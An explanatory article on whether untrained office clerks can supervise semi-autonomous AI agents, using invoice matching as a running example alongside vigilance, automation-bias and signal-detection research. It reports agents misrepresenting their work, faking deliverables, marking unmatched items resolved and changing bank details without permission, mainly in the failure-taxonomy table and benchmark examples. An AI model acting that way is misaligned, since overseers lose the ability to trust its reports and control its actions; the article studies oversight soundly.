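# Can ordinary office workers supervise semi-autonomous software agents?

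## What supervising a software agent involves

A software agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser, files or email. In an accounts department, for example, an agent can take over invoice matching. It opens each supplier's invoice, looks up the purchase order, compares quantities and prices, and drafts a payment, which a clerk then approves or holds. The agent is semi-autonomous because it takes most steps without asking anyone but needs a person's approval for certain steps, in this case the payment. The clerk is an ordinary office worker, someone who knows the business task but has no special training in AI, software engineering or monitoring automated systems.

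Such arrangements are spreading quickly. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) counted fifteen times as many active agents in the company's Microsoft 365 office software in March 2026 as a year before, and eighteen times as many in large enterprises. An agent counted as active if it was used on just one day in a 28-day period, so the count is generous. Microsoft also commissioned a survey of 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries. Half named quality control of AI output as a human skill that matters more as AI takes on more work. 86% said they treat AI output as a starting point, not a final answer, but this doesn't show how many errors they find. About 16% were advanced users who give agents complex or multi-step work and redesign their routines around them. Microsoft sells these agents, and the survey excluded people who never use AI at work, so the shares for office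 workers in general must be lower.

Knowing the task helps the clerk see that a figure in a draft is wrong, and knowing the agent helps the clerk decide where to look. The clerk knows the task well enough to remember that one supplier always bills freight separately, that a round sum from the printing firm is odd, and that a credit note from March is still open. But the clerk mostly lacks knowledge of how the agent fails. Its summary may describe a check that never took place, or it may get two hundred invoices right and then fill a gap in the next one with a likely-looking number. An AI engineer would understand these failures but would mostly lack the clerk's knowledge of the task.

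### Sheridan's five functions

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied undersea robots, aircraft and other automated machinery, used the term "supervisory control" for work in which a person directs and corrects an automated system instead of doing the task by hand. He divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

For the invoice clerk, planning means deciding which suppliers the agent handles, how large a price difference it may let pass, and above what sum a manager must sign. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions and settings for the agent. Monitoring means following the work and looking at the drafts. Intervening can range from holding one payment to taking back the whole batch. Learning happens afterwards, when the clerk changes next month's plan after noticing that the agent keeps mishandling credit notes.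 *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops that connect these functions. A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching, when the supervisor corrects an instruction in the middle of a job. A longer one runs through learning back to planning, between jobs.

In an office, the five functions may be split among several people. In its blueprint, Microsoft gives the IT department control of agents' identities, permissions and policies, and asks employees to organise their work around "intent and review". A clerk in such a firm may meet the agent only at the approval screen. The clerk would monitor and intervene, but have little say in the planning and teaching that determine which errors reach that screen.

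That would leave the clerk with the hardest part, monitoring. In the philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people find monitoring the most difficult function to perform well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. They also describe a "Secretary Agent" that sorts a research leader's mail, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves every action, the agent saves no time. If the leader only looks at the overall pattern now and then, individual harms go unnoticed. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put more of their effort into setting rules, limits and conditions for when the agent must stop and ask before it runs, and into inspection and revision afterwards. For invoices, one such condition might be that any change to a supplier's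 bank details goes to a person. The proposal is sensible, but somebody has to foresee which cases deserve a stop, and the cases nobody foresaw still reach the clerk's queue looking like all the others.

Observation of people at work supports this. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced software developers use coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervised. The study expanded Sheridan's five functions to seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (writing recurring guidance into files the agent will reuse). Waiting and reviewing are the most revealing additions, because much of the supervision consisted of inspecting work the agent had already done. The developers had at least three years' experience, and the researchers chose them partly because they could judge an agent's output critically. The study therefore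 describes how competent supervisors organise the job, but not how well a clerk would do it.

### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's ironies

How many mistakes a supervisor can catch depends on when the system involves them. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At the next few levels the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the choice within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 8 it informs the person only if asked. At level 10 it ignores the person.

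The invoice agent's payment step is at level 5, since no money moves without approval, but its earlier steps are higher on the scale. Choosing which purchase order to compare with which invoice is at level 8, because the clerk learns of the choice only by opening the trace, the agent's record of its steps and reasons. A mistake in that choice therefore reaches the clerk as part of a level 5 approval request, so an approval button alone is weak evidence of how much of the work a person controls.

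*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of what goes wrong in such a division of labour. It deals with industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and they leave the operator the rest, which is watching the system and taking over when it fails. People watch badly when little happens (the vigilance decrement), and they check less once a system has usually been right (complacency). Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators used to build up by running it.

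Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check those decisions by making them again. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This applies even more to office agents than to chemical plants. A clerk with 300 drafts to review before lunch cannot match each invoice afresh, because that would take the whole morning that the agent was supposed to save. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems, where a person rarely has to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person.

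The argument applies only in part. The clerk has time that Bainbridge's operators lacked, because a draft payment can wait and a reactor cannot. However, Baum and colleagues observe that Sheridan's framework was developed for physical systems with a clear ground truth. A plant operator can read gauges tied to temperature and pressure, while the clerk has only the agent's own fluent account of its work and must open other documents to find independent evidence.

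### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring how well someone supervises requires a few terms from signal detection theory. In a hypothetical example, the agent drafts 500 payments, 20 of which contain an error, and the clerk examines every one.

| | Clerk holds the payment | Clerk approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft contains an error | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Draft is correct | 24 (false alarms) | 456 (correct approvals) | 480 |

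The hit rate is 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate is 24 out of 480, or 0.05. Neither rate means much alone, because a clerk who held every payment would have a perfect hit rate but would also hold every correct payment.

The theory separates two things that affect these rates. Sensitivity is how well the clerk can tell bad drafts from good ones, and the response criterion is how suspicious the clerk must be before holding a payment. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. For this clerk, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. The criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], or about 0.7 for this clerk. A higher c means the clerk needs stronger grounds to hold a payment.

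As month end approaches and suppliers complain about late payment, the clerk starts to hold only the drafts that look plainly wrong, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01. If sensitivity stays at 1.9, the hit rate must drop to about 0.33, so the clerk catches 7 of the 20 errors and misses 13. A training course in spotting bad invoices would address the wrong problem, because the clerk can still spot them as well as before but is less willing to object.

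People are more likely to make that change when errors are rare. In the table, one held payment in three is a real error, which is tolerable. If the agent improves until only 2 drafts in 500 are wrong, and the clerk's two rates stay the same, about one hold in 22 is justified. A clerk who holds 21 correct payments for every real error will get complaints from colleagues and may well raise the criterion. Psychologists call the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare the prevalence effect, and it can lead the clerk to miss a larger share of the agent's errors as the agent improves.

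### Four chances in a row

The table assumed that the clerk examined every draft and that each error showed in what the clerk examined. Offices guarantee neither. A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps the separate conditions apart. For a person to stop an error, four things have to happen in turn:

- The error is visible: some sign of it appears in material the clerk can open.
- The clerk checks that material.
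- The clerk, having checked it, recognises the error.
- The clerk, having recognised it, stops it in time, before the money leaves or the email goes out.

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the overall chance of stopping an error is the product of them all. With invented values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.34, so about two in three errors would get through even though no single value looks alarming.

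| Situation | Visible | Checked | Recognised | Stopped in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Training improves recognition | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Busy clerk checks one draft in five | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Busy clerk, with the same training | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Fuller trace, which fewer people read | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

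The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Training that raises recognition from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 17 percentage points for a clerk who usually looks, but only 5 for one who seldom does. The factors also affect each other. A longer, more complete trace makes every error visible in principle, but if its length discourages people from reading it, the office is less protected than before.

The chain also helps in interpreting experiments. When researchers give people documents and ask them to find mistakes, nearly everyone checks, so the hit rate mostly measures how well people recognize mistakes. The same people will stop a smaller share of mistakes at their desks, where they have other work to do. The chain leaves out false alarms, so a full account of a supervisor must also include them.

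### What there is to catch

How often an agent's work is wrong depends heavily on the task. The Remote Labor Index, a hard test, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects across 23 fields, from data analysis to architecture. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the typical project takes about 11.5 hours of human work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put the best score at 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

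The best agent still falls short of a professional's standard on nearly six projects in ten, after a year in which such agents improved more than sixteenfold. Neither figure gives an error rate for matching invoices, which is far more routine than the design, video or 3D modelling that many of the projects involve. But office work is harder in another way. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that benchmark tasks of this kind are well defined and self-contained, while much office work is not.

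Epoch AI, a research group, tried agents on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria the group applies to human employees, and that a person still had to find and fix each remaining mistake. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six reached the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

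One mistake in the October trial shows why an agent's errors can be hard to recognise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set the limit on their output so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A conscientious reader would have come across the error but might not have recognised it, because a result from a faulty setup reads like any other result. Mollick (2026) similarly observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' weak points are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

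Other errors are hard to notice without inspecting the work closely. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a case from the Center for AI Safety in which GPT-5.5 delivered a faked picture of a 3D model. Only someone who opened the model file and inspected the geometry could have known. The article also reports that when the Center tried using an AI to judge the work, the AI overrated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold. An office that has a second model check the first, so that its clerks don't have to, should expect some of the same overrating.

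The fullest source on the various things that go wrong is a taxonomy by Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They then used a language model, checked against human annotators, to find accounts of agents handling a delegated task in ways the user had not wanted. They sorted the resulting 6,623 instances into 23 categories and seven groups. The invoice examples in the right-hand column are invented.

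| Group | Share of instances | What it might look like with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent rereads one blurred scan for hours, or hands the batch back half done |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction to hold invoices from new suppliers |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Its summary reports a match with a purchase order it never opened |
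| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It changes a supplier's bank details without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It gives a guess at an illegible amount as certain |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It sends one supplier's prices to another |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It marks unmatched invoices as resolved to clear the queue |

The shares describe what people complain about on Reddit, mostly in communities about coding or building with language models, not how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between the Reddit ranking and the failures those users reported encountering. The researchers also excluded failures caused by lack of ability, such as an agent being unable to solve a coding problem, so a clerk faces ordinary mistakes as well as the failures in the table.

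The survey's most useful result is that people expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories of failure and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to spot. Across all the categories, failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to spot, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Participants rated disabling a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work never done as both serious and hard to spot. They considered an agent that stops too early annoying but easy to notice. These ratings are opinions, and no one tested them by planting errors for participants to find. The participants use agents constantly, and 45% of them work in software engineering. Some may also have rated a failure as serious because they doubted they would spot it.

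Some participants had changed their habits after a bad experience. One, whose agent had altered more than the task required, now reads the list of actual changes before accepting anything instead of relying on the agent's summary. The clerk could similarly open the purchase order for each of the 500 drafts, which would take about a minute per draft.

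## Laboratory tests: the clock test and the simulated cockpit

At a minute per draft, comparing all 500 payments with their purchase orders would take the clerk more than eight hours, nearly all of it spent on payments with nothing wrong. Psychologists have studied work of this kind since the Second World War, when British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review chapter mainly about tank crews, recounts that the operators had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but noticed fewer blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

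### Mackworth's clock test

In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one equal step each second. Now and then it moved two steps at once, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so at most one movement in a hundred was a jump.

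Some participants watched for two hours without a break. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then more gradually over the remaining hour and a half, according to the National Academies chapter. After the 10 percent fall, they still caught most of what they had caught at the start, though the fall was quick and Shalev calls it drastic. Other participants rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches and recovered completely.

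Mackworth also gave people something else to attend to. One group had to listen for a telephone call while watching the pointer, and waiting for the call made them worse at the task overall. After an hour the phone rang, a message encouraged them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, treat the call as a helpful interruption and write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This group's results alone don't show whether the interruption or the encouragement helped. Another group watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They had been told to be on high alert and expect more jumps at that point, but they did no better.

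Many later experiments found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Limiting clerks to half-hour sittings would therefore prevent little of the decline within each sitting, though breaks between sittings should let them recover.

### What makes the decline larger or smaller

The event rate is the number of things a watcher must inspect per minute, most of them harmless. The National Academies chapter reports that several researchers consider it the display feature that most affects performance. People detect signals more slowly and less accurately when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

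Relying on memory can also make monitoring less accurate over time. In an experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise. Others heard the same tone repeatedly and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms both fell over 45 minutes in all groups, but sensitivity (d′) fell only among people who had to compare from memory at the faster rate. Checking an invoice against its purchase order is like the first task when both are side by side on one screen, and more like the second when the clerk has to close one document before opening the other.

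Stronger and longer-lasting signals are easier to detect, and detection also declines less when signals are strong. Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, tested signals that lasted much longer. On a simulated air-defence display, each of six aircraft symbols normally showed the letter G. Occasionally one G changed to an F for 20 seconds. Over three hours, 24 participants detected virtually every change, so Adams measured their response times instead and found that they became slower. From this and related experiments, Adams concluded that the decline in performance was small or absent in complex tasks of this type and probably of little practical consequence for most systems. In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent similarly expected no decline in detections where signals remain available.

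This is encouraging for the clerk, whose draft payments do not disappear after a second. But a wrong amount that resembles the right one can be mistaken for it even when the clerk looks directly at it, unlike an F among Gs.

Breaks also help. In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) had National Guard trainees watch a ring of lamps that lit up in turn and report when one failed to light. Twenty trainees watched for 90 minutes without stopping, and twenty others spent ten minutes outside the booth after each of the first two half-hours. Detection stayed high and almost constant in the group that took breaks, but dropped and stayed low in the other. The result was similar whether there were 24 signals an hour or six.

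Bergum and Lehr also put trainees in pairs. Pairs who could tell each other about signals kept a high joint score for the full 90 minutes, no doubt partly because a pair scores if either member notices. When the two could chat about anything except the signals, neither did significantly better than people working alone. So a second clerk at the next desk is useful mainly if the two compare what they have found.

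The main source for the size of the effect is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarise. It covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. The effect size was the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch, divided by a measure of the variation in scores. The mean was 0.71, which is substantial. The table gives the results for tasks with letters, numbers or other symbols, the tasks closest to paperwork.

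| Comparison | Event rate | Conditions | Mean drop in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything needed is present | Low | 1 | 0.00 |
| Everything needed is present | High | 30 | 0.47 |
| From memory | Low | 3 | 0.78 |
| From memory | High | 5 | 0.76 |
| All 138 conditions, including sensory tasks | | 138 | 0.71 |

The average of 0.71 is very weak evidence about the clerk, who reads symbols at a low event rate. Only 4 of the 138 conditions combined those two features, and even those may have been much faster than office work, since the slow condition in Parasuraman's experiment had 15 events a minute and the clerk sees about one.

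Teichner was less impressed by the decrement in an earlier survey, *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), which compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals. With stationary signals, the decrement was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger decrements, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. Teichner also complained that few researchers had established how well their participants could detect the signal before the watch began, and that most participants had too little practice. None of the available studies was really acceptable by Teichner's original criteria.

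### Depletion, boredom or reluctance

Researchers still disagree about why the decline happens. Some think watching is hard work that depletes a limited supply of attention, so more demanding watches should produce a steeper decline. Others attribute the decline to boredom and mind-wandering, because watching gives people too little to do and they start thinking about something else. In that case, the decline should be worst on easy, monotonous watches.

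The effect of event rate favours depletion, as does an experiment in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*. Participants responded to a stream of digits but had to hold back when one particular digit appeared. When the task was demanding, the share of correct restraints fell from 0.59 in the first block to 0.50 in the fourth. When it was easier, the share stayed around 0.65. A pure boredom theory would predict the reverse. However, Klein and Feltmate cite other researchers who think the digits are too easy to tell apart for this to be a good test of vigilance.

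The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with the depletion theory, because people improved at once without any rest. Adams similarly found that people slowed less over time when they had to make a simple decision about each signal, even though this added a little work. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of a large data set in which an apparent loss of sensitivity was actually due to lapses, moments when participants did not respond to the signal at all. These lapses are consistent with mind-wandering, although exhausted people might lapse too.

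A third possibility is that watchers report fewer signals because their expectations change, even if they are neither tired nor bored. They begin an experiment expecting more signals than they get. As they learn how rare signals are, they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, so hits and false alarms both fall. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account.

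Such reluctance is hard to distinguish from a real loss of sensitivity. Participants in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms, even at the start, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall. If they then become more reluctant to respond, only the hit rate falls, and the calculated d′ drops even though their sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues tested this by having people respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, and these near misses drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets and near misses only, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less able to tell the two apart.

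Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues overreach if they mean that sensitivity never falls. Klein and Feltmate expect several explanations to hold at once, with the mix depending on the task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still present the cause as a central open problem. The dispute matters for an office because different causes need different remedies. A lighter load would help an exhausted clerk but might make a bored one perform worse, while a clerk who has grown reluctant to object needs a reason to object more readily.

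### When errors are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the prevalence effect with an artificial version of airport baggage screening, in which people searched images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets make up well below 1% of cases in real cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

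These experiments are closer to the clerk's job than the clock test is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use fleeting signals, while a screener looks at a complex image that stays until the screener moves on. A draft payment also stays on the screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites similar results from people looking for a letter T among Ls, and from trained radiologists and transport security officers, so the effect is not limited to students or to luggage.

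A shift in the response criterion alone can produce such a rise in misses, as it did for the clerk at month end. To illustrate with Wolfe's miss rates, suppose that when half the images contain a target, people wrongly report one in 5% of the empty images (an invented figure). With a hit rate of 0.93, d′ is 1.48 + 1.64, or 3.12, and the criterion c is about 0.1. If d′ stays the same and the hit rate falls to 0.70, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.005, and c rises to about 1.0.

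The next table shows what that does in 1,000 images, 10 of which contain a target. The last row shows the criterion that would give the fewest total mistakes, c = ln(990/10) ÷ d′, or about 1.5.

| Criterion | Misses | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (c = 0.1) | 0.7 | 49.5 | about 50 |
| Shifted to match 30% misses (c = 1.0) | 3.0 | 4.7 | about 8 |
| Fewest mistakes (c = 1.5) | 4.6 | 1.2 | about 6 |

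By missing four times as many targets, the searcher cuts total mistakes by more than 80%. Someone who cared only about that total would go further and miss nearly half the targets, so the shift is quite reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A neutral criterion (c = 0) would be best only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Sending a large payment to a fraudster's account may well be that much worse than holding a correct payment for an hour, but missing a small freight overcharge is not. If a clerk becomes equally relaxed about both, the change is sensible for small overcharges but dangerous for large payments.

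Other causes probably contribute. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* mentions the habit of ending a search too soon, as well as a stricter threshold for calling something a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that in some experiments people may get used to pressing the key for "absent" and press it too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people mentally disengage when targets are rare.

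The last two would need different remedies in an office. A short delay before an approved payment goes out would help a clerk who pressed the button too quickly and noticed straight afterwards, but not one whose mind had wandered.

### Watching automation while doing other work

In the clock test and the baggage task, people searched for signals themselves. A supervisor of automation instead has a machine to do the searching, and must notice when it fails. The danger is complacency, which means checking the machine less than is warranted.

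The classic study is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel. Automation handled a third task, monitoring the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

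After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The researchers took this as evidence of complacency. When system monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and equally well with constant or variable reliability.

The single-task group had less to do yet did well, so a boring display alone cannot explain the result. Monitoring got worse when it competed with work that needed the person's hands and eyes, and people apparently gave less attention to the task that the automation was already doing. The automation's steady performance seems to have let people in the constant group stop watching, perhaps because each ten minutes was like the last. High reliability alone cannot explain this, because the group included people whose automation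 stayed at the low level.

Whether this is "complacency" is debatable. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and the task with an automated helper is a natural choice. To show that people checked the automation too little, researchers would need a standard for how often they should have checked it. Neglecting the automation led people to miss failures, but the time they saved may have improved their flying.

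Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the evidence contradicts it. It leads to omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the clerk pays an invoice twice because the invoice agent failed to flag the duplicate. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the clerk agrees to the agent's recommendation to pay a new bank account even though a letter on file gives different details.

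In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The students who relied only on their flight instruments did better, with a much higher response rate than those with the aid.

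The result is striking because both groups could fly by their instruments, so the aided students could have ignored the aid and done just as well as the others. But they were students using a basic simulator, and their results may exaggerate the effect on professionals.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, finds both problems in experts as well as novices, and reports that simple practice does not cure complacency. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-type pilots in scenarios that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and careful pilots may simply have been more likely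 to describe themselves as accountable. A memo reminding office clerks of their responsibility is therefore unlikely to help much.

### From the cockpit to the accounts department

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, compared the classic vigilance task with 39 driving tasks that researchers had used to study vigilance. They compiled 18 features of the classic task from the most-cited vigilance research of each decade. On average, the driving tasks clearly shared only 36% of these features, and none shared more than 12. Nearly half the features were impossible to judge from the published descriptions. People often cite the vigilance decrement as if it applied to any long task. If driving experiments overlap so little with the clock test, that assumption needs the same scrutiny for office work.

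The table applies some of those features to a clerk reviewing an agent's drafts.

| Feature of the classic task | Does the clerk's work share it? |
|---|---|
| Signals are rare and come at unpredictable times | Yes, if the agent is good |
| Harmless events look very much like signals | Yes |
| Signals are clear to someone who is looking for them | Only for some errors |
| Signals disappear quickly | No, the draft waits |
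| The task is long and monotonous | Often, but the clerk can stop |
| The watcher is alone | Usually not |
| The watcher must compare events from memory | Depends on the screen layout |
| Nobody tells the watcher how well they are doing | Mostly; a supplier may complain later |

The steep early drop in detection on the clock test is the finding least likely to carry over to office work. A clerk can look away for ten seconds without missing anything, and can take a break when concentration fails. Adams's participants caught almost everything but took longer as the session went on, and clerks might do the same. A clerk who slows down but still has to finish by noon will open fewer purchase orders. They would miss errors in the orders they left unopened, even though they could still recognise an error in any they opened. People approving a coding agent's actions may also refuse fewer of them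 as a session goes on, but growing reluctance to refuse could explain that as well as fatigue could.

Rereading protects the clerk less than it seems to, because it helps only with drafts that already look odd. A clerk who has approved a draft that looked fine has no reason to reread it.

The prevalence effect should carry over best, because the clerk also works through a queue of mostly correct items and decides when to move on from each one. The exact miss rates will not carry over. Wolfe's participants knew what sort of target they were looking for, whereas an agent can go wrong in ways the clerk has never seen, which should make misses more common. Misses probably become more common still because the clerk has no list of the agent's true errors and judges how common they are largely from those that come to light. A clerk who misses half of the errors will think the agent makes half as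 many as it does, and may then want even stronger evidence before holding a payment.

In the 1993 experiment, the people who missed failures had other work to do, as does a clerk who reviews payments between phone calls and emails. The clerk has also seen the agent be right for months, whereas the participants had half-hour sessions. But the simulator demanded constant steering, while the clerk can usually put the other work aside. The single-task result therefore suggests an easy precaution, giving the clerk a set time to review drafts and do nothing else. This may not work as well as it did in the laboratory, where the participants had come only to catch failures.

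Agents also differ from the simulator's automation in how their reliability changes. An agent may handle ordinary invoices almost perfectly for weeks and then do badly on credit notes, or after a software update. Variable reliability kept people alert in the simulator, but there the changes came every ten minutes and people could notice the pattern. A change after three months of good results is more like constant reliability followed by an unexpected drop.

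Automation bias should carry over to the office too, where checking may be harder because the clerk's evidence is in other documents, while the students had their instruments in front of them. But Skitka and colleagues' result doesn't mean that an office would do better without the agent. Their unaided students had the same flight to manage as the others, whereas a clerk without an agent would have to match every invoice by hand and would make mistakes too. If the agent makes few enough errors, the office could make fewer wrong payments even though the clerk overlooks more of the agent's errors.

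When the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. A clerk may likewise sincerely remember comparing an invoice with its purchase order, without having done so, because that is the normal routine. For an office trying to find out how well its clerks check, the software's log of which documents they opened is better evidence than their memory.

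## HR and finance managers reviewing documents with planted errors

The people in those laboratory tests watched pointers, luggage and simulated instruments, and many of them were students. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested experienced managers on the sort of paperwork they review at work. The researchers planted errors in job descriptions and budget documents, and gave managers differing accounts of who had written the drafts.

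The researchers, one from Boston University and three from the research institute of the consulting firm BCG, wanted to know whether calling software an "employee" changes how well people check its work. Some firms now give an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisational chart. The paper's example, "Heath Ledger", is much like the invoice agent. It matches invoices with purchase orders and drafts an approval memo, but cannot release a payment until a manager signs off.

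### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives from HR and finance departments in private firms. All had at least two years' professional experience and reviewed the relevant kind of document at least once a quarter. Like the invoice clerk, they knew the business task, but they ranked well above the clerk, and two-thirds were directors or more senior.

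In an initial survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. At the end of the survey, each respondent checked a short document for errors to provide a baseline score.

About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the main task. They had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, and they could highlight passages, flag errors and leave comments. Managers in one group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Another group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart. The last group read that the author was Alex, a human employee who had also been on the team for six months. The documents and errors were identical in all three groups.

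However, the stories differed in familiarity as well as in label. The tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for half a year. People have good reason to check a new tool closely, whatever it is called, so familiarity could explain some of any difference between those two groups.

The paper reports the hit rate under the name "recall". It also reports precision, the share of a manager's flags that marked a real error, and its main score, F1, combines the two:

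F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Flagging every line therefore gives a poor F1. Unlike the false-alarm rate used earlier for the clerk, precision depends on how many errors there are to find.

### The average effect was close to zero

Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work found 41% of the planted errors, even though the documents were of a familiar type and the managers were doing nothing else. Seventy percent of their flags were correct.

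The AI employee label changed the hit rate by less than half a percentage point. Managers who thought a human had written the drafts also found about 41% of the errors. The label had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. These results cover the 813 people who passed an attention check, except for the error detection results, which cover the 713 of them who submitted reviewed documents. The margin of error on the hit rate is about four percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out a large average effect but not a small one.

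The picture was different among managers whose firms already had AI agents on the chart.

| Outcome | AI tool group, all managers | Change with "AI employee" label | AI tool group, firms with agents on the chart | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 41% | about 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Precision | 70% | −3 | 70% | −8 |
| F1 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
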